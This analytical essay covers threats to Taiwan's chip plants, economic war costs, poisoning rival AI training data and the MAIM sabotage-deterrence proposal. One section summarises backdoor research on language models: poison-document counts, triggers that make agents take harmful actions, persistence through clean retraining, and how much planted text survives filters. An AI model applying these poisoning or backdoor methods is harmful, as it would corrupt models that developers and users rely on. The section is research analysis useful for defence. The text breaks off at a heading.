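In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) say they think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to invade successfully within 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. If this is roughly right, the United States can no longer depend on convincing China that an invasion would fail (deterrence by denial). McKinney and Harris recommend convincing China that it would lose more than it gained even if the invasion succeeded (deterrence by punishment).

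Their argument depends on several other premises. They think Chinese leaders see growing drawbacks to leaving Taiwan alone, because its people identify less and less with the mainland. They also assume that these leaders weigh drawbacks and care about other goals, such as economic growth and order at home. Finally, they argue that China relies on Taiwanese chips. In 2020 China made only 6 per cent of the chips it used.

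In "Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan", McKinney and Harris propose that Taiwan and the United States plan to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invades, which would leave China's technology companies without chips during a war. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. Under their plan, Taiwan would also prepare a long resistance campaign and threaten to fire missiles at chip plants on the mainland. The United States would organise sanctions, might let Japan, South Korea and Australia develop nuclear weapons, and would assure China that it does not support Taiwanese independence. McKinney and Harris accept that no single punishment would be enough to deter an invasion.

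A simple formula captures the part of the argument that concerns chips. Suppose China expects to win. Its expected gain from invading is

*V* − *W* + (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*,

where *V* is the value it places on ruling Taiwan, *W* is the cost of the war apart from chips, *G* is what it would gain by capturing working plants, *L* is what it would lose if the plants stopped, and *p* is the probability it gives to their destruction. Raising *p* from zero to one reduces the expected gain by *G* + *L*. The threat therefore works best if China expects to profit from the plants or depends heavily on them, and if it believes Taiwan would carry the threat out.

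It is hard to convince China that Taiwan would destroy the plants, because once an invasion has begun, deterrence has failed and destroying them would add to Taiwan's losses. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the plants once an invasion was confirmed. They also suggest that Taiwan's leaders publicly promise never to let an enemy have the plants, and that the United States offer refuge to the plants' engineers.

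An automatic mechanism could also destroy the plants on a false alarm. If the chance of this were 1 per cent each year, the risk over a decade would be almost 10 per cent. McKinney and Harris cite Sweden's threat during the Second World War to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded. Germany did not invade, but the threat may not have been the reason, because Germany could buy the ore anyway.

### Objections and replies

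The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made semiconductors there and would want it just as much if it were poor. On this view, *V* in the formula is so large that *G* and *L* hardly matter. In a reply published by Taiwan News, McKinney and Harris deny claiming that China wants Taiwan for its chips. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, adds that China has wanted the island for 75 years and has not invaded because the costs exceeded the benefits. Chips are now among those costs and benefits, and at least one prominent Chinese economist has called for seizing TSMC.

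This answers the objection in principle, but the threat could still change Beijing's decision only if it were close. Eric Chan of the US Air Force thinks the threat is too small to change even a close decision, because any war over Taiwan would do China far more economic damage than the loss of some chip plants. Roger Cliff (2022), in a podcast also called *Broken Nest*, agrees. He notes that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, and that a war would probably end them. He also doubts that outsiders can calculate how much loss Beijing would accept, since the value of unification is mostly symbolic and Chinese leaders' hold on power may depend on achieving it. But he thinks any additional loss China would face helps a little to deter an invasion.

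Taiwan's officials have mostly argued that the threat is unnecessary. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators that China could not make chips in captured plants if foreign suppliers cut them off. Even if China owned TSMC, he said, "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg", according to Taiwan News. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise thinks Washington could disable the plants simply by forbidding American companies to support them.

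If they are right, China would suffer the loss *L* whatever Taiwan did, so a plan to destroy the plants would add nothing. McKinney replies that Chinese engineers would eventually find ways to run the plants, as they have found ways to make better chips than expected with older machines. But SMIC already owned those older machines and had experience with them, while nobody in China has run an extreme-ultraviolet machine commercially. A better reason to doubt an embargo is that governments would have to maintain it for years while their own companies were desperate for chips, and Beijing could offer to resume deliveries in return for spare parts. Destroying the machines would rule out such a deal.

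The proposal has been badly received in Taiwan. In May 2023 the American congressman Seth Moulton mentioned at a conference the idea of telling China that the United States would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, responded that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, Taiwan News reports. The premier said a clip circulating on Chinese social media had taken Moulton out of context. According to the Taiwanese broadcaster FTV News, Moulton had stressed that he was describing a debate among policymakers and did not favour the idea.

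Chinese officials and state media had by then spent months accusing Washington of planning "the destruction of Taiwan". The Council on Foreign Relations fears that such talk makes Taiwanese people distrust the United States and less willing to fight. McKinney blames a disinformation campaign that left out that the proposal applied only if China invaded, and says he and Harris never wanted the United States to act alone.

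Some Americans, however, have come closer to that position. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, compared destroying the plants to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940. Elbridge Colby, whom Donald Trump later nominated as the Pentagon's head of policy, wrote in 2023 that it would be insane to let China take TSMC untouched, according to a news story that XYang2023 reposted in *Trump's Undersecretary of Defense for Policy*. Taiwanese people could therefore reasonably worry about American intentions without believing Chinese propaganda.

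McKinney and Harris answer that their critics often want the United States and its allies to declare war on China if it attacks, and that this would be much worse for Taiwan than losing its chip plants. They also note that the chairmen of two Taiwanese chipmakers, including TSMC, have called the industry a "silicon shield", meaning that China would hesitate to invade because war would disrupt its chip supply. War would cause that disruption even if Taiwan did nothing, but Taiwan would have to plan the deliberate destruction of its plants and explain it to voters.

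The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* raises the objection that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its missiles. Because a chip takes months to make, the objection would matter little in a short war, but it could matter a good deal in a long one.

### Remote shutdown

In May 2024, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC have ways to disable extreme-ultraviolet machines if China invades. The full Bloomberg story, republished by TechCentral, says that ASML reassured Dutch officials it could shut the machines down remotely, and that the Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had earlier told CNN that an invasion would leave its plants unable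 to operate.

The only public evidence is one report with unnamed sources and some suggestive remarks. Nobody has announced who would give the order or whether the machines could be restarted afterwards. McKinney concludes that Taiwan and ASML appear to have adopted a version of his idea, but the evidence doesn't establish this, since the companies may have planned only to protect their technology.

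He prefers a remote shutdown to explosives because it could reach all the machines almost at once and would be less likely to happen by accident. Involving ASML and the Dutch government also makes the threat more credible, because Taiwan's leaders would not have to decide alone. He warns that the shutdown might fail if China had already cut Taiwan's communications. A reversible shutdown would be a more believable threat, because Taiwan could use it with less regret and resume production if the invasion failed. It would also be less severe, since China might hope to restart the machines too.

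Remote shutdown and demolition are poor answers to a blockade. In 2026 American intelligence agencies reported that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade, according to Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning* (2026). Eyck Freymann, a scholar interviewed in the article, thinks Beijing would rather isolate Taiwan by using inspections and military drills to scare off shipping companies and insurers. Taiwan seems very unlikely to destroy its main industry in response to Chinese coastguards searching ships.

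### What a war would cost the world

Bloomberg Economics modelled five possible futures for Taiwan, from war to reconciliation. In the worst, a war between the United States and China, the world would lose $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 per cent of its output (Insurance Journal, 2026). Taiwan would lose 40 per cent of its output, China 11 per cent and the United States 6.6 per cent (The Asia Business Daily, *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*).

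The estimate adds up damage from lost chips, disrupted shipping and sanctions, and falling financial markets. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) lists its assumptions about chips in *若台海開戰「全球恐蒸發10.6兆美元」 彭博報告揭各國逃不掉*. It assumes that the world loses all Taiwanese production, including 31 per cent of the world's supply of older kinds of chip, and that China stops exporting chips, which removes another 32 per cent of that supply. Outside China, production then falls by 75 per cent in advanced electronics and by 65 per cent in other industries that need chips. In a blockade, the falls are 60 and 30 per cent.

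Industries that use chips directly produce about $6 trillion a year, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *حرب الـ10 تريليونات دولار.. الصراع الأمريكي الصيني في تايوان*. If they lost two-thirds of that, the direct damage would be $4 trillion, less than half of the total. This rough calculation leaves out the effects on their suppliers, but it supports Chan's view that much of the cost of a war is unrelated to chip plants.

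Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. The model already assumes that the plants stop, so destroying them would hardly change the first year's loss. Destroying them would, however, greatly increase losses in later years, because intact plants might reopen after a ceasefire. ASML shipped just over 200 extreme-ultraviolet machines between 2016 and early 2024. If half of them were in Taiwan, replacing them would take about four years at that average rate, though ASML probably builds them faster now.

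The largest uncertainty in the model is what governments would do. A blockade without sanctions or fighting would cost much less. The Rhodium Group, a research firm quoted in The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*, estimates that such a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk.

### Would China gain in AI?

China might consider blockading or destroying the plants itself, because the United States has more to lose in AI.

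| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power in a 2025 sample | about 75% | about 15% |
| Leading designer's output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | Nvidia, 23 million | Huawei, 880,000 |
| Where that designer's processors come from | mostly Taiwan | mostly SMIC in China |
| Other foreign needs | memory from South Korea, packaging in Taiwan | memory, spare parts for foreign tools |

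The first two rows come from Epoch AI's research. If Taiwanese production stopped, the United States would lose most of its supply of new accelerators, while Huawei could in principle continue production. China would also lose American chips, but export controls and Beijing's restrictions had already cut its direct purchases. Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad would keep access to those already installed, unless Washington cut it off.

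However, stopping new deliveries would leave American owners with the chips they already have. If they received only half of Nvidia's output for 2026, Huawei would need 13 years at its current rate to produce that much computing power. If Huawei doubled its output every year, it would need about four years. It might struggle to maintain its output, because South Korea would be unlikely to supply memory during a war and SMIC would lose access to foreign parts. The United States or Taiwan might also bomb SMIC's plants.

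China would probably narrow the gap most if it stopped Taiwan's exports for several years without provoking a wider war, but that combination is unlikely. Nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, including 58 per cent of China's seaborne imports, according to a CSIS study described in Prokerala's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). A blockade would also give the United States time to move its remaining chips to military and research work. An attack on the plants therefore looks like a very expensive way to delay American AI, though a Chinese government that had already decided on war might welcome the delay as a side effect.

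### How plants outside Taiwan change the calculation

TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. The plant made $514 million in profit in 2025 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges*, 2026), about 2 per cent of what the whole company earned in the third quarter of 2026 alone. TSMC has finished the building for a second plant and expects large-scale production there in the third quarter of 2027. It plans to install equipment in a third from September 2027 and is preparing the site for a fourth (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). In July it promised at least four more, which brought its total American commitment to $265 billion (James, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*, 2026).

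On Epoch AI's figures, if plants outside Taiwan could make 4 per cent of Nvidia's chips, American supply would still slightly exceed Huawei's. But TSMC's Arizona plants depend on Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals and equipment. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permission to build an advanced packaging plant in Arizona, according to LatestLY's *TSMC Advances Arizona Fab 2 Mass Production to Second Half of 2027* (2026). Until one opens, a war could leave Arizona able to make processors but without enough capacity to join them to their memory.

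Dependence on Taiwan will fall slowly, because TSMC is expanding there too. Observer counts nearly 20 TSMC plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan. The American plants would be most valuable if Taiwan's engineers could reach them, so the evacuation that McKinney and Harris propose becomes more useful as more of them open. But in 2022 Chiu said that Taiwan's war games included no such evacuation.

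Moulton worries that American plants could make war more likely, because China might conclude that the United States would no longer defend Taiwan. McKinney argues that the more Washington restricts China's chip supply in peacetime, the less China has to lose in a war, and the weaker the threat to destroy the plants becomes. He adds that seizing Taiwan's chip industry may look more attractive if China's own fails to catch up. If both are right, the silicon shield will weaken as the two rivals become less dependent on Taiwan, although each would then also lose less if the plants stopped.

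## Corrupting a rival's training data and training runs

A state could try to spoil a rival's AI models rather than attack its chips. It might plant text that the rival's developers later collect as training data (data poisoning), or use insiders and hackers to interfere with a training run. Experiments since 2025 show that a few hundred planted documents can give a small model a hidden fault, but not that planted text could make a leading model worse in general. The corruption could also spread to other countries' models, including the attacker's own.

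### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. The training data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

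The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this data. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough. With 250, models of every size learned the behaviour, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's data. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

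Leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a simple fault. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data. The experiment also left out most of the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a separate test, the team taught a model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that fault.

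### Follow-up experiments in 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hidden fault planted through training data would survive later training. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned data, then used only clean data to turn them into agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. The fault made an agent take a harmful action that the researchers had chosen in advance. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, the most effective version of the fault appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 93 per cent of test prompts in the largest model and 13 per cent in the smallest. Ordinary tests did not reveal it, as the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent after the first stage of training and the clean one 58.3 per cent.

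However, 0.1 per cent of that data was about half a million documents. For a less effective version of the fault, cutting the number to 2,500 reduced the share of prompts that triggered it from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent. These figures are rough because they come from single runs. Still, 2,500 is ten times the number of documents used in the 2025 experiment, and the fault rarely appeared, so the figure of 250 probably applies only to very simple faults.

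Larger models may not be more vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a competitor. The text shifted the preferences of small and large models by about the same amount before any later training. Later training on clean data then reduced the shift to 7 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters and to less than 3 points in one with 1.3 billion. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. The two teams planted different kinds of fault, so both could be right, but it is hard to predict from their results what would happen in a leading model.

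*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) questions whether the number of poisoned documents needed is constant. It studies fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model. Models train on examples in batches, adjusting their weights after each one. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the fault once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the fault persisted even among 400,000 clean examples. Adding clean data can therefore protect a model when the attacker has planted barely enough poisoned examples to cause the fault. It may help less in the long first stage of training, since the largest model in the 2025 experiment still learned the fault from only one poisoned document per billion tokens, far less than one per batch.

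### Why a hidden fault is not a weaker model

A model that produces gibberish after one phrase is as useful as before to anyone who never types that phrase. To slow a rival down, an attacker would have to make its models worse at ordinary work. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in small models. They used perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and found that the increase roughly follows

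*Δ* = *C* × *ε*^*a*,

where *Δ* is the relative rise in perplexity, *ε* is the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Because they were studying general decline, they used a larger poisoned share than studies of hidden faults do.

Suppose that poisoning 1 per cent of the data raises perplexity by 10 per cent. If *a* is 1, poisoning 0.00016 per cent raises it by 0.0016 per cent. If *a* is 0.5, the rise is still only 0.13 per cent. The formula may not hold for such tiny shares, but the result agrees with the unchanged test scores that Hu and colleagues found. If a rival trained on 10 trillion tokens, 1 per cent would be about 60 million documents of the length used in the 2025 experiment. Planting that many would be a huge operation that the rival would be much more likely to notice.

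Help Net Security, reporting on the Maryland and Sandia model of AI rivalry, nevertheless concluded from the 2025 finding that poisoning a rival's data is a "low-cost method of sabotage". Clancy and Naugle (2026), who describe the model in *AI Sovereignty*, are more cautious. They write that data poisoning may have significant effects but leave it out of the model for now. Writing 250 documents costs little, but an attacker cannot infer from that how much the rival would lose.

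Developers also remove a lot of planted text without looking for it. Graf and colleagues simulated one openly published filtering process, and only 5.5 per cent of the collected pages with planted text got through. An attacker could respond by planting more. Some developers have an AI model rewrite web pages before training on them. In the simulation, this removed planted gibberish but left about two-thirds of planted false claims intact.

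Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect the data and the finished model. Hu and colleagues are less confident that inspecting the data would work, since a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. They recommend checking an agent's intended actions before allowing them. This seems the better protection against harmful actions, because the developer does not need to know what triggers the poisoned behaviour, but it would not catch a model that quietly gives bad advice.

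### Checkpoints and recovery

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so that they can resume from an earlier point if something goes wrong. For some of their tests, Souly and colleagues resumed training a public model from a checkpoint saved halfway through.

Suppose corruption begins on day 20 of a run and the developer finds it on day 60. If the developer has a clean checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from day 20, it loses about 40 days of training. If it saves checkpoints only once a week, the last clean one is from day 14 and it loses 46 days. Without a clean checkpoint, it loses all 60 days. The developer also needs time to investigate, and if it cannot tell when the corruption began, it may have to go back further than necessary.

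Even so, the chips are undamaged and can do other work during the investigation. The developer could also assign twice as many chips to the repeated run and might then make up the 40 days in about 20. A delay of 40 days is about a fifth of the average gap between the best Chinese and American models.

Checkpoints are less useful against poisoned documents scattered through the data. If a 90-day run contained 250 of them, the model would train on one about every nine hours, so almost every checkpoint would have been trained on at least one. But in the 2025 experiment the fault appeared only after models had trained on roughly a hundred or more poisoned documents, so an early checkpoint might still be usable once the developer had removed the remaining ones from the data. If the fault were as narrow as producing gibberish after one phrase, the developer would probably block the phrase and keep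 the model.

### Tampering from inside

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that insiders could tamper with a rival's data or models, and that hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints. It says the results of training are hard to predict even without sabotage, which would help to hide it. The paper compares such sabotage with Stuxnet but gives no example of it happening to an AI developer.

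The claim is partly plausible. An insider could get around the filters that remove planted web text, and a company that expects some training runs to fail may not suspect sabotage. But Halder and colleagues note that a model's average error on clean text follows well-known curves as its size, data and compute increase. A developer that compares its run with those curves should notice a large shortfall in performance, though it could easily mistake a small one for bad luck. Specific abilities are harder to predict, so damage to one of them might stay hidden for longer.

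The need for secrecy therefore limits the damage, as Lindsay argued it did with Stuxnet. At recent growth rates, tampering that wasted a tenth of a rival's compute would set it back about six weeks, as much as destroying a tenth of its chips. To keep the rival behind, the attacker would have to tamper with run after run without being caught. It would also have to reach several companies at once, because the United States and China each have more than one leading developer, and any it missed would carry on as normal.

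The case for tampering is stronger if one training run matters far more than the rest and a few weeks' delay would give the attacker time to negotiate or finish its own project. Tampering would also kill nobody and leave the chip plants both countries rely on undamaged. But the attacker would need someone in place before it knew which run mattered, and it might not be able to tell whether the tampering had worked.

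### How corruption can rebound

Text planted on the public web can reach any developer that collects it. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, provides 97 per cent of the documents in one large open dataset and all of those in two others. An attacker trying to poison Chinese models could therefore also poison American ones. It could warn its own companies which text to remove, but each warning would make a leak more likely. Planting text in the rival's language would reduce the risk to those companies' models but not eliminate it, since many developers train on several languages.

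Corrupted training data may harm bystanders more than either rival. Graf and colleagues think developers who publish their data are more exposed, because an attacker can study their sources and filters. They also worry about smaller languages, where planted text would make up a larger share of the available text. Large companies in the United States and China can afford to search for faults and retrain their models, while a university or a small country may not be able to.

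A fault in a model with published weights would spread further, because other developers build on such models, as Yandex did with Alibaba's Qwen. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that adapting such a model with clean data may not remove a hidden fault. Companies in many countries, including the United States, use Chinese open models, so an American operation against Qwen could harm American companies.

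Corruption also cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, which is hard to achieve while hiding the sabotage itself. A government could announce that it can corrupt training runs without saying where it has done so. The rival would then probably check its data and staff more carefully. It might also blame an ordinary failed run on sabotage and retaliate.

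A hidden fault might be most useful in war, if the attacker could make a rival's military model fail at a chosen moment. For this to work, the rival's armed forces would have to adopt the corrupted model and still be using it when war came, and the attacker would need a way to trigger the fault. Developers replace their models often, so the opportunity might last only a year or two. A third party could also discover the fault and use it first.

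A faulty model could also be more dangerous to the attacker than a sound one. If a nuclear-armed rival used the model to help interpret radar or satellite data, a failure during a crisis might lead it to think that an attack had begun. Corruption that made a model generally less reliable could cause accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that if one state loses control of its AI, every state is in danger. An attacker that secretly made a rival's models harder to control would add to that danger, and it could not warn the rival without revealing the sabotage.

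## The proposal to deter a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each leading state would threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects, in the hope that nobody would start one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplied AI developers with training data. MAIM is named after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. Critics doubt that the threat would stop a determined rival, and some think it would make war more likely.

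### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rival states will see such a project coming.
3. They can disable it before it succeeds.
4. Every state knows this, so none will try.

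The first premise depends on how far apart the rivals are. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the United States would not automatically gain supremacy by reaching superintelligence a week before China. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain how a small lead might grow. They expect an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, and quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a state that started its recursion seven months before its rival would have made almost six years of ordinary progress by the time the rival started.

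Critics think such a gap is less likely. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that progress has been gradual and that China has stayed close behind the United States. They add that China could probably steal an American model, and that well-protected nuclear forces might still deter a state with much better AI. A reader defending MAIM in a comment on their article suggested counting theft as sabotage because it also narrows the gap. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the proposal as an example of hype about AI and deterrence among people in the AI industry.

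Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion depends on two more, which Wildeford and Delaney supply. Assuming that the United States leads, the threat works only if China would rather risk war than accept American domination, and the United States would rather accept limits on its own AI than fight a war with China.

Wildeford and Delaney also complain that the original paper does not say whether it predicts that states will behave this way or recommends that they should. Agreed rules might prevent some accidents if governments would sabotage a rival's project anyway, but if they would not, announcing the threat could create a new danger.

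### From espionage to open war

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. A state begins with espionage to find out what its rival is building. It may then use insiders or hackers to spoil training runs or chip production in secret. If that fails, it can launch open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station. The next step is missile strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. The most severe step is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

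Hendrycks and Khoja see the lower steps partly as a way for a state to communicate, starting with mild interference to show that it objects and is willing to go further. But they also say that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project whoever is responsible. The general risk may deter in this way, but a government that doesn't know who is objecting doesn't know what it must stop doing or whom to negotiate with.

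The original paper and the reply recommend several measures to prevent an unnecessary war:

- Governments should explain the ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war.
- They should improve their cyberattacks, so that they can disable a project without using missiles.
- They should build large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer civilians.
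- They should use inspections and other checks to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.
- They should avoid protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

Some of these measures have drawbacks. Remote sites would save lives in an attack, but they would make it easier for a government to decide to attack. The last measure would require a country to leave some of its most valuable infrastructure exposed, which would be hard to explain to voters after the attacks on data centres in 2026.

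### Whether rivals would see the decisive progress

The most detailed case that states might not detect a rival's progress is Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He thinks the proposal relies too much on watching chips, compute and data centres. Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much and are harder to see from outside. His example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been monitoring Chinese AI for years.

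Arnold adds that intelligence agencies would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, and their security is poor, so China may have the easier task. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but their laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. A breakthrough might also come too fast for either government to understand it and respond.

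He distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A government might miss a real bid for dominance, or it might attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud service for which China had bought many chips. The second mistake could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a real bid in any year, and an agency detects 90 per cent of real bids but also raises the alarm in 10 per cent of ordinary years. If the government attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

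Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is a problem with any race to superintelligence. They think MAIM would help, because the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to accept inspections. AI-assisted inspections of data centres and location checks on chips could eventually replace some of the spying. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

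David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the decisive progress, an intelligence recursion, might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. A few months might be enough time to respond if spies noticed the start, but satellite images would not show it, because a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are automating research or answering customers' questions.

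A government must also understand the importance of what it sees. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis all doubt that states would have enough foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on foreign AI projects, and that military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. The means of sabotage would therefore probably be ready, but political leaders would still have to decide that the danger justified using them.

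### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem. A country might approach superintelligence through many small advances, none large enough to justify an attack, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made a similar objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation. Mazarr later argued in the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for doing so.

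Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does have a red line: an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival started one. If a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to be a safe line, they would use inspections to enforce earlier limits.

They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. Governments could begin with a rough idea of what is unacceptable and clarify it through continuing talks.

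The power grid is a poor comparison, though, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, even if they had disagreed beforehand about how much damage would justify a nuclear response. A rival could automate its research gradually and keep a few people to approve the results. It could then say truthfully that its research was not fully autonomous, while gaining nearly all the speed that the others feared. The line might become workable if governments agreed on something measurable, such as the amount of compute that AI systems use for research without supervision, but they would need access to the laboratories to measure it.

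### How much time an attack would buy

A rival can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers are getting better at spreading training across many sites, which would leave fewer decisive targets. They also say a determined government could put its data centres underground. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

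Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too large and too hot to bury easily. The original paper estimated that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. It would still be vulnerable to hackers, insiders and attacks on its power supply. Hendrycks and Khoja also think powerful states could block the supply chain for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a developer could otherwise spend on research.

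These are good reasons to think a state could cause serious damage, but weaker reasons to think it could cause a long delay. Epoch AI tracks 44 per cent of the world's compute. If an attacker found and destroyed that share of its rival's compute, the rival would regain its old level in less than eight months if its compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. A project that depended on a few very large sites would suffer more. Blocking the supply of new chips would prolong the delay, but at some risk to the attacker's own supply.

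An eight-month delay would roughly cancel the present American lead in models. China might consider that worthwhile, since MAIM requires only that nobody gets far ahead. But Hendrycks and Khoja want the arrangement to last for some years, until governments can replace it with a better one. The attacker would therefore have to keep attacking, as the Allies did at the German fuel plant at Leuna, while the victim improved its defences and retaliated.

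### Whether losing the project is enough of a punishment

Even if sabotage would succeed, threatening it might not deter a rival. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses much the same thing by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Abecassis likewise doubts that sabotage would harm a dedicated rival enough to deter it.

Suppose a successful project is worth *D* to a state, and rivals stop it with probability *q*. Let *c* be everything the state loses by trying and failing, compared with never having tried. On average, trying pays when

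(1 − *q*)*D* > *qc*.

If Rehman and colleagues are right that *c*, a state's loss from a sabotaged attempt, is close to zero, the state can expect to gain by trying even when sabotage nearly always works. If sabotage works nine times out of ten, *c* must be more than a ninth of *D*, the value of dominating the world, to deter the state. If it works only half the time, *c* must be greater than *D*, which is hard to achieve with so large a prize.

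Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to carry on. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods might persuade it to use safer ones. If it refused all negotiation, other states would at least know its intentions and could plan accordingly.

A better answer may be that if rivals threatened to sabotage only an intelligence recursion, a state that stopped short of one could keep its commercial and military AI. Sabotage would put those at risk too, because the same data centres may serve all three purposes, so *c* could be large. This answer depends on a clear line between a recursion and ordinary AI work, because without one a state could not be sure that restraint would protect its data centres.

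### Whether anyone would believe the threat

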